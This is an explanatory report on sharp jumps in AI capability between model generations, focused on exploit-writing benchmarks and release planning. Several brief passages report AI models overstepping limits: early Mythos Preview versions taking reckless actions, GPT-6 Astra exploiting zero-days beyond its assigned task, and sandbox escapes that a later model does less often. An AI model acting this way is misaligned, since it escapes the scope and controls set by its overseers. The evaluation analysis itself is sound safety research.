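# Sharp capability jumps between AI model generations and what they mean for release decisions

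## What counts as a sharp capability jump?

Early in 2026 Anthropic, a US developer of AI models, tested whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could turn known flaws in the Firefox web browser into working attacks. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, that model produced 181 working attacks. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report both results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They add that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

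A sharp capability jump is a rise from near-zero to frequent success on a defined task between one model generation and the next, under comparable test conditions. There is no agreed threshold for "near-zero" or "frequent", so some cases will be borderline, but the Firefox result clearly qualifies.

A model that makes a sharp jump on one task may not make one on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 problems in which a model must reproduce a known software flaw from a short description. This is a clear improvement but not a sharp jump, because Opus 4.6 already succeeded most of the time.

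The two tests also cover different skills. Vulnerability discovery means finding a security flaw in software, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in many widely used programs but almost never wrote a working exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not know about, so no fix exists. The Firefox flaws in Anthropic's test were not zero-days, because Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed them in the next version.

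The term "sharp jump" only describes test results. Emergence is the stronger claim that an ability appeared in larger or later models and that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller or earlier ones. Researchers dispute how often this happens.

### Generations and checkpoints

A generation is a model that a developer releases to succeed one of its earlier models, as Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training, and one named model can have several. Anthropic's staff, for example, began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model.

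The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview, then tested a newer checkpoint of it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both checkpoints carried the same name, so this was not a jump between generations, but a developer relying on the earlier test would have underestimated the later model.

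### How testers measure success

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The simplest measure is the success rate, or pass@1, which is the share of single attempts that succeed. When Anthropic ran the formal version of the Firefox test, Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or about 72%.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

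pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred tries. Which figure matters depends on the use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for tools where one success is enough. Where customers need consistency, it recommends measuring the chance that all k attempts succeed. With a 75% success rate, three attempts all succeed only about 42% of the time. One success is enough for an attacker who can check his own results and can fail without serious consequences. A near-zero pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, therefore gives some reassurance about him, but less than it appears to.

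The formula can also overstate a model's performance, because real tasks differ in difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. On that evidence, repeated attempts could raise its score to around two thirds but no further.

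Time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated reliability such as 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% version. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time t:

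p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The constants a and b come from the model's results. The 50% horizon is the task length t at which a − b·log t equals zero. The 80% horizon is the length at which the expression equals log 4 (because 80% to 20% is four to one), so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. In AISI's tests of hacking skill, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

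This number measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time for which a model can work alone. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A tenfold rise in time horizon is also not always the same size of step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A large multiple is weak evidence of a sharp jump unless we know where on the scale it happened.

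### What has to stay the same between two tests

A model's score depends on the test setup as well as the model. One part of the setup is the token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write while attempting a task, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the leading models' estimated 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Testing an old model at the smaller budget and a new one at the larger would therefore show a big rise even if the models differed little or not at all.

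A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. Claude Code, for example, lets a model read and edit files and run commands. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. Before its main test, METR does this by trying a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a scaffold that suits it and removing failures unrelated to ability.

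Hardware can also affect scores. When Anthropic gave models five times as much computer memory on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, scores rose by 1.54 percentage points. That increase is too small to be mistaken for a sharp jump, but the effect of changing the token budget could be. Test conditions don't have to be identical, but the token budget, scaffold and elicitation effort should be similar enough that differences in them cannot explain the result.

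A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 hacking challenges from a benchmark called Cybench, and the model solved every challenge on all ten attempts. A better model could not score higher, so its improvement would not show up on Cybench.

Time horizons have a milder form of the same problem. METR put the 50% horizon of an early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's tasks at the time were too short to give a precise figure. When models can do nearly all the tasks in a set, the estimate also depends more on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent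 models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

Reports of a "leap" in AI may compare a model with its predecessor, a model with the trend across all leading models, or today's best score with the best score from a year or more ago. Only the comparison with a predecessor can show a jump between generations. The Firefox result is this kind of comparison because both models came from one developer and were tested on the same kind of task a short time apart.

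New models can also be compared with the trend to check whether progress across the field has sped up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of leading models on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

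A model can far outdo its predecessor and still be on trend. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a developer that releases a new generation every 14 months would be exactly on trend with a horizon about eight times longer each time. Conversely, a developer that ships small updates every few weeks could pull ahead of the trend without any single step that anyone would call sharp.

The choice of trend also affects whether a jump counts as sharp. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks, measured from 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 3.6 months for the November 2026 update to the same measure. A model could be far above the older line and on the newer one. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it drew a line through its own best models, using a combined score from many benchmarks. Progress leading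 up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the line. Anthropic's progress had sped up by any of these figures, but it is unclear by how much within that range.

Comparing a model with those of a year ago produces the most striking numbers but is the least useful comparison for a release decision. Anthropic notes that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench programming benchmark, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. Several releases, possibly from different developers, can fall between two such scores, and each may have been a modest improvement. The best model could also already solve 40% of the problems at the start of that year.

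A practical reason to prefer the predecessor as the baseline is that a developer deciding how to release a model mostly has safeguards and access rules it built for the previous one. The size of the jump from that model is a rough guide to how poorly they may fit the new one. The jump is an incomplete guide to danger, though, because the new model may only match what a rival already sells.

### The release problem

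Developers usually give a new model first to their own staff, then to outside testers and selected partners, and then to the public through an app or a programming interface (API). Some then release open weights, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open.

Staged release means widening access in steps, depending on time, evidence or safeguards. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing it in four sizes over nine months. Trusted access means opening restricted abilities to vetted users, such as organisations defending critical software. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview partners access on these terms.

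The case for releasing a model in steps is that the developer can undo the early ones. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) points out that while a model runs only on servers its developer controls, the developer can update or withdraw it with little disruption. The developer can't do this with weights that others have downloaded. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

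Developers prepare safeguards, tests and access rules before they know what the finished model can do, so a plan that assumes a small improvement can fail if the improvement is large. Many plans rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Because safeguards take time to build, a careful developer starts preparing them at a lower level of ability. The gap between that level and the threshold is called the safety margin.

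Suppose a developer plans to have strong safeguards in place once a model writes working exploits in half of its attempts, and to start preparing them at 20%. If success rates climb from 5% to 25% to 45% over three generations, the developer has time to prepare. If they go from about 1% to 72% in one generation, as in the Firefox test, the first model to trigger preparation already needs the safeguards. A margin reliably protects only against jumps smaller than itself, and nobody knows the size of the next jump in advance. A very wide margin also has drawbacks, since most new models are not sharp jumps, and Solaiman argues that closed release concentrates power in the companies that hold the models and limits outside research.

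Testing after training and before release does not fully solve the problem, because the tests take time and are incomplete. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. A developer can also miss behaviour that appears only in real use, after its own staff have the model. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, its first such review. The review went well, but early versions later took reckless actions in internal use, and Anthropic concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it first gave them to staff. It had struggled to imitate long working sessions on networked computers in its automated tests.

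OpenAI describes a comparable experience in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It could cut off its own staff overnight, which would have been harder with paying customers and impossible with anyone who had downloaded the weights.

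## How suddenly did hacking ability rise between models?

Mythos Preview's 72% success rate on Firefox is the best-known evidence of a sharp jump in hacking ability, but it does not mean that the model could exploit 72% of the browser's flaws.

### The Firefox test, bug by bug

Anthropic tested each model on crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. A crash often means that a program has mishandled its memory, and an attacker can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of the program. Anthropic grouped the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five attempts per category, or 250 in total. It told the model to start each attempt from one category, but the model could look through all the crashes and choose which to work on.

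For full marks, the model had to copy a secret to another folder. Code on a web page should never be able to do that, so the model needed arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any command on the target. A model that gained only partial control of a crash got half marks.

Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 181 attempts and gained partial control in another 29, so it made some progress in 84% of all attempts. The older model, Opus 4.6, made some progress in 15.2% but succeeded fully in only 0.8%, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

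Nearly all of Mythos Preview's full successes relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. When Anthropic reran the test without the crashes those two bugs caused, the share of full successes fell to 4.4% for Mythos Preview and to about zero for Opus 4.6. The share of attempts that gained at least partial control barely changed for Mythos Preview, at 85.2%, but halved to 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview achieved code execution with four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 did so with only one, and unreliably.

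The 250 attempts therefore mostly measured whether a model could pick out two unusually useful bugs and finish an exploit for one of them, rather than how it did on 250 separate problems. The result still counts as a sharp jump, because choosing a target is part of an attacker's job and one good bug is enough. But it is little guide to how Mythos Preview would do against a browser whose makers had already fixed the easiest bugs. Judging by the second version of the test, it would usually make some progress but seldom finish an exploit.

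Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, had a higher rate of at least partial success without the two bugs (12%) than with them (4.4%). After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 had identified the two bugs as promising and spent its attempts failing to exploit them, and that it explored more widely and succeeded more often without them. A low score can therefore come from a poor choice of target as well as a lack of skill, so a near-zero baseline is weaker evidence of low skill than it appears.

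The gap between the models appeared again in a second measurement. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 gives results for three models on the same scaffold. Mythos Preview produced full exploits in 70.8% of attempts, close to the original figure, and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, did so in 8.8%.

The Opus models give a different picture of how sudden the rise was. Anthropic kept releasing them alongside the more capable Mythos models, and in September Anthropic reported 52.4% for Claude Opus 5. Anyone who followed only the Opus models would have seen full exploits go from 0.8% to 8.8% to 52.4%. Those are steep steps, but the 8.8% would have served as a warning. The first Mythos model came with no such intermediate result. (The Opus models are not an independent experiment, since Anthropic released the later ones knowing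 what Mythos Preview could do.)

### From crashes to control

To test more programs than Firefox, Anthropic uses roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. The model gets one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, which are places where a program takes in outside data. Anthropic then grades the worst crash the model can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a control-flow hijack at tier 5, which gives the attacker complete control over what the program does next.

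Carlini and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs.

Mythos Preview's count at the two lowest tiers was a little over twice that of the older models, and at the top tier it had ten successes where they had none. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a rate of only 0.14%, so this is not a sharp jump in the sense used for Firefox. The absolute number matters more here because each success was a previously unknown way to take over a program that Google's tools had already tested heavily, and the model had no hint about where to look.

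The results are good evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at tier 5 than Opus 4.6, which scored zero, but they don't show that the older model could never succeed. If Opus 4.6's true success rate were a tenth of Mythos Preview's, or about one in 7,000, it would have had a 37% chance of scoring zero in 7,000 runs.

### Tests that Anthropic did not design

Anthropic designed and ran both of these tests itself, and outsiders were suspicious. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a friend in cybersecurity who thought the model sounded overhyped. The friend complained that Anthropic had not made clear under what conditions the model found flaws or how much people had helped it.

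Two public benchmarks partly answer this complaint. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report Mythos Preview's results on both in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They work at Anthropic, but university researchers led the benchmarks' design.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 flaws that Google has since fixed in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in its Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 together with the fix for one flaw, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. Unlike in the Firefox test, V8's sandbox and other defences stay on. A program checks which of 16 steps the model has completed, from reaching the flaw to running arbitrary code, so no person or AI model has to judge the result. Anthropic ran the Claude models, and the benchmark's designers then verified the results and transcripts.

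Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any of them with the same scaffold. One rival model succeeded on two, but only with a proprietary scaffold.

The difference looks smaller when measured in steps. Mythos Preview completed an average of 9.9 of the 16 steps, against 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cheng and colleagues found that the other models mostly got stuck trying to escape V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview was the only model they tested that could do this reliably. Improvement on one difficult step was therefore enough to turn many partial attempts into complete exploits.

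ExploitGym is a larger benchmark, with 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. In the standard version, each model has two hours per flaw, uses the scaffold its developer recommends, and faces fewer defences than in ExploitBench. An attempt counts only if the model exploits the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (about 17%) and Opus 4.6 on 15 (under 2%). If exploits through other flaws also count, the totals are 226 and 36.

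These percentages understate how well the models did, because some of the flaws probably cannot lead to code execution. The benchmark's designers estimate that 60–70% can, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If 65% can, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws, and Opus 4.6 exploited under 3%.

GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, with 120 successes, but had none on ExploitBench. The obvious difference between the benchmarks is that ExploitBench leaves more defences on. So Mythos Preview's lead over its rivals was largest on the task most like a real attack.

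When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the released version of Mythos Preview came out clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 and well above the previous trend. Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people concluded in the spring that the two models were about equal. Several comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others used benchmarks that were nearly saturated.

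Not every test of exploit writing shows a break from the earlier trend. Anthropic also tested its models on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. It took 12 contracts that thieves had robbed since January 2026 and gave each model eight attempts to rob a copy of each contract in a simulation. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model, and was the only model to succeed on all 12. This was a large gain, but the amount Anthropic's models stole had already been doubling in less than a month, and Cheng and colleagues describe the new result as a continuation of that trend.

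### What the models did with real software

The benchmark results match what Carlini and colleagues saw when they tested Mythos Preview on software in everyday use. In one case, with no human help after the first request, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, and wrote an exploit that gives an attacker complete control of the machine. A security company had already shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw with a person guiding it. For this flaw, the newer model no longer needed an expert's guidance, which is a large change for attackers who have no expert.

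Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Each exploit let an ordinary user of a computer take full control of it.

Mythos Preview also failed at some tasks. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them remotely because Linux has several layers of defence. It also found a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, but could not write a working exploit for it. An outside tester reported that the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

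### Did the ability to find flaws jump as well?

The evidence for a jump in vulnerability discovery is much weaker. Anthropic's newer version of the OSS-Fuzz test helps separate discovery from exploit development. It has about 830 entry points, each known to have at least one input that causes a crash. The table compares its results with those from Firefox, using figures from Anthropic's June and September system cards.

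| Model | Caused any crash (OSS-Fuzz) | Took full control (OSS-Fuzz) | Wrote a full exploit (Firefox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 0 targets | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 targets | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 targets | 70.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 targets | 88.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 targets | 98.0% |

Opus 5 caused crashes about as often as the Mythos models did, but it took full control of far fewer programs. Even Opus 4.8, which rarely finished an exploit, caused a crash at more than 60% of the entry points. However, four of the five models scored between 76% and 80%, so the test may be close to saturated.

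CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws from a description, is also essentially saturated, according to Epoch AI. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

Real-world figures appear to show a sharper rise. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. The rise began when Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to selected companies through Project Glasswing, its restricted release programme. But the programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so many more people were searching for flaws, with far more computing power. An older model might also have found many flaws on that budget. A proper test would give an old and a new model the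 same budget and the same code, but no test like this has been published at this scale.

Some evidence suggests that older or weaker models could already find much of what Mythos Preview found. AISLE, a security start-up, says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence against Anthropic's claim than it may seem, because recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is easier than finding it among thousands of files.

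The other evidence comes from curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer library. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI quotes curl's lead maintainer, who saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

The curl result is the most direct comparison with earlier tools, but it can't settle the question. If those tools had left almost no flaws in curl, even a far better model would have found almost nothing. The result shows that older tools were good enough to clean up one exceptionally well-maintained program.

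The maintainer of radare2, a free program for analysing other software, writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he had early access to an OpenAI security programme and fixed everything it found. In the autumn he signed up for a free scanning service that Anthropic runs with Mythos. Two weeks later he received 372 reports and found no false alarms among them. He concluded that Mythos had found far more than the earlier scan.

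His case doesn't cleanly compare models either, because several months passed between the scans and he gives much of the credit to Anthropic's scaffold, which builds the program, runs it and confirms each crash. One person maintains radare2's million or more lines of code as a hobby, so it probably had more flaws left to find than curl did, and both reports could easily be accurate.

Mythos Preview may have improved more at judging flaws than at finding them. Epoch AI notes that Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and curl's maintainers both remarked on how few false alarms the model raised, although four of the five reports in curl's case, a small sample, were wrong. False alarms were probably rare because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real. Anthropic's contractors also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the flaw exactly the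 same severity rating in 89% of them.

For one large class of flaws, however, false alarms had little room to fall. Existing software can automatically confirm whether a program has mishandled its memory. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 flaws of this kind that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. Any fall in false alarms since then must come mainly from flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview finds many of these, but they don't compare it with Opus 4.6.

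Opus 4.6 was already finding serious flaws regularly, so the public evidence does not show models going from almost never finding flaws to finding them often. Fewer false alarms would still be valuable, since an expert has to read every report.

### OpenAI's step to Astra

OpenAI's most important step in hacking ability came in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 Sol was already strong, so this was not a sharp jump. At launch, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing only about a third as much text. Penligent, a security company that collected OpenAI's launch figures, gives its ExploitBench score as 78.5%. On ExploitGym, the score rose from 30.3% to 42.4%.

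OpenAI did not fully trust the perfect score because ExploitBench uses public flaws, and a model may have read about them, or even seen exploits for them, in its training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. On this test, Astra scored 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

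Both models did far worse on the new flaws, but contamination may not explain all of the drop. The new flaws may be harder, and OpenAI reports the new test as a rate of full code execution, whereas the usual ExploitBench score gives credit for partial progress.

Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws that neither model is likely to have seen, so the improvement was probably real and larger than the public benchmark suggested. But the test included only 20 flaws, so a few lucky or unlucky cases could change either score a lot.

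During this test Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in an exploit, although its task was only to exploit the flaws it had been given.

OpenAI then had security experts test Astra on a browser and an operating system that had been hardened against attack. In the browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it found several flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control.

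Based on this evidence, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached "Critical", a capability threshold in its safety policy. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI published no matching expert assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, so these results don't show how much of Astra's ability was new. They do show that a model can reach a critical threshold without a sharp jump on any published benchmark if its predecessor was already close.

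### Specialist models and the newest results

OpenAI also trains versions of its models specifically for security work. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5%. This gap is mostly a difference in willingness, because the test measures how often a model responds to such requests, and OpenAI trains its general models to refuse many of them.

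Tests of ability show much smaller differences between GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on ExploitBench within the usual 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when both models had 600, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Penligent says OpenAI attributes this partly to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

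An earlier specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, where the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored about 26%. In the benchmark's standard two-hour test, however, GPT-5.5 had 120 successes, or only 13%. Comparing a figure from one source with a figure from the other would therefore show a false jump in ability.

Anthropic's later Mythos models have improved in smaller steps. The rate of full exploits on Firefox rose by about 18 percentage points from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, and by about 10 more to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The company reports that it is better at finding vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests, less likely to break out of sandboxes (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The same model is on general sale as Claude Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards on security and biology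 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

The Firefox test is nearly saturated because Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in only 222 of 410 runs, but Astra has reached the maximum score. OpenAI's set of 20 recent flaws is harder. Astra scored 39% on it, so it can still measure large improvements. But this kind of test soon goes out of date, because the flaws are now public and later models may train on them.

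## Have coding, tool use and reasoning jumped in the same way?

Outside hacking, the closest match to the Firefox result is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which models from two developers went from very low to substantial scores in a single generation. Coding and computer use also improved a lot during 2026, but the older models could already do much of the work. On paid freelance projects, the success rate rose quickly over at least two steps.

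### Coding

SWE-bench Pro is a harder coding benchmark than SWE-bench, with 731 real programming problems. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 53.4% of them and that Mythos Preview solved 77.8% in April. The newer model cut the share of unsolved problems by about half, a large gain for one generation, but Opus 4.6 could already solve more than half of the problems. By contrast, the same two models' rate of full exploits on Firefox rose from under 1% to 72%.

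Contamination could explain part of the gain, because the problems come from public code. Anthropic used Claude to look for signs of memorised answers and removed suspicious problems from the comparison. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, notes that the gains remained however strictly Anthropic filtered the problems.

Mythos Preview improved most on a version of the test in which the problems include screenshots or design drawings. Opus 4.6 solved 27.1% of these and Mythos Preview solved 59.0%. Anthropic used its own test software for this version. Mythos Preview's score varied between 56.4% and 61.4% across trials, which is far too little to explain the gain.

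The following step was much smaller. CodingFleet reviewed Claude Fable 5 at its release in June and gives it 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, only 2.5 points above Mythos Preview. Newer coding tests leave more room for improvement. On one of them, FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rise from 32.4% for Fable 5.1 to 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at the same effort setting. As in the earlier jump on SWE-bench Pro, one generation brought a clear gain over a model that already succeeded fairly often.

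### Software time horizons

METR's time horizon estimates are too uncertain to show whether Mythos Preview was a jump in coding, although the measure should be good for finding jumps because it has no fixed maximum score. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's range for an early Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, falls entirely within that interval, so the results fit a large improvement, a small one or none.

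METR had already tried to fix its shortage of hard tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but the set still had only 31 of these (METR, 2026). A month later, METR described the new set as nearly saturated.

METR also tested a version of Mythos Preview from February or March, before the one Anthropic launched in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* argues that this led some readers to underestimate the jump. Its author had predicted a horizon of about 40 hours for the launch version, based on a combined score from many benchmarks. METR's tasks at the time could not have confirmed or refuted that figure.

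METR's May 2026 update also lacked time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so readers could not track either model family generation by generation. The doubling time of about 3.6 months that Faisal gives for November describes the whole field, so it cannot replace those missing measurements.

### Tool use and computer use

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) and Fable 5.2 (November) allow a cleaner comparison because the models are from the same family and Anthropic tested both with their safeguards on, normally at the highest effort available.

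Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, up from 83.5% for the earlier Fable model. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, it scored 51.4%, up from 31.4%. Neither gain is a sharp jump. The AutomationBench gain is large, but Claude Opus 5.5, released between the two Fable models, had already reached 42.5%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2, at 53.9%.

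The biggest change in the same set of results was in robotics. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated test, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. No other model in the comparison scored above 40%. This doesn't meet the definition of a sharp jump, because Fable 5.1 was already well above zero, but anyone planning from Fable 5.1's results would have badly underestimated Fable 5.2.

### Freelance work

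*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. This looks like a leap from almost nothing if we see only the first and last figures, but several models came in between:

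| Model | Release | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's comparison includes no model from the ten months between the first two rows, so the rise from 2.5% to about 20% could have been steady or sudden. However, three models from two companies reached nearly the same level within three weeks, so the level is unlikely to have come from one company's lucky result or from training aimed at this test.

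Fable 5.2 then more than doubled Fable 5.1's score in ten weeks. Extra effort probably doesn't explain the gain, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort and the other models at their highest setting. Fable 5.1 already completed more than one project in six, so this was a fast climb rather than a jump. At this speed, the distinction may not matter much to people who sell freelance work.

The two models were much closer on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, where the score rose from 61.5% to 66.1%. The gap may be smaller partly because a rubric allows partial credit, while the Remote Labor Index counts only projects that match the professional's work.

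### Puzzle games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and aim. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people with no preparation solved every game, while the four leading models at the March launch scored between 0.10% and 0.50%.

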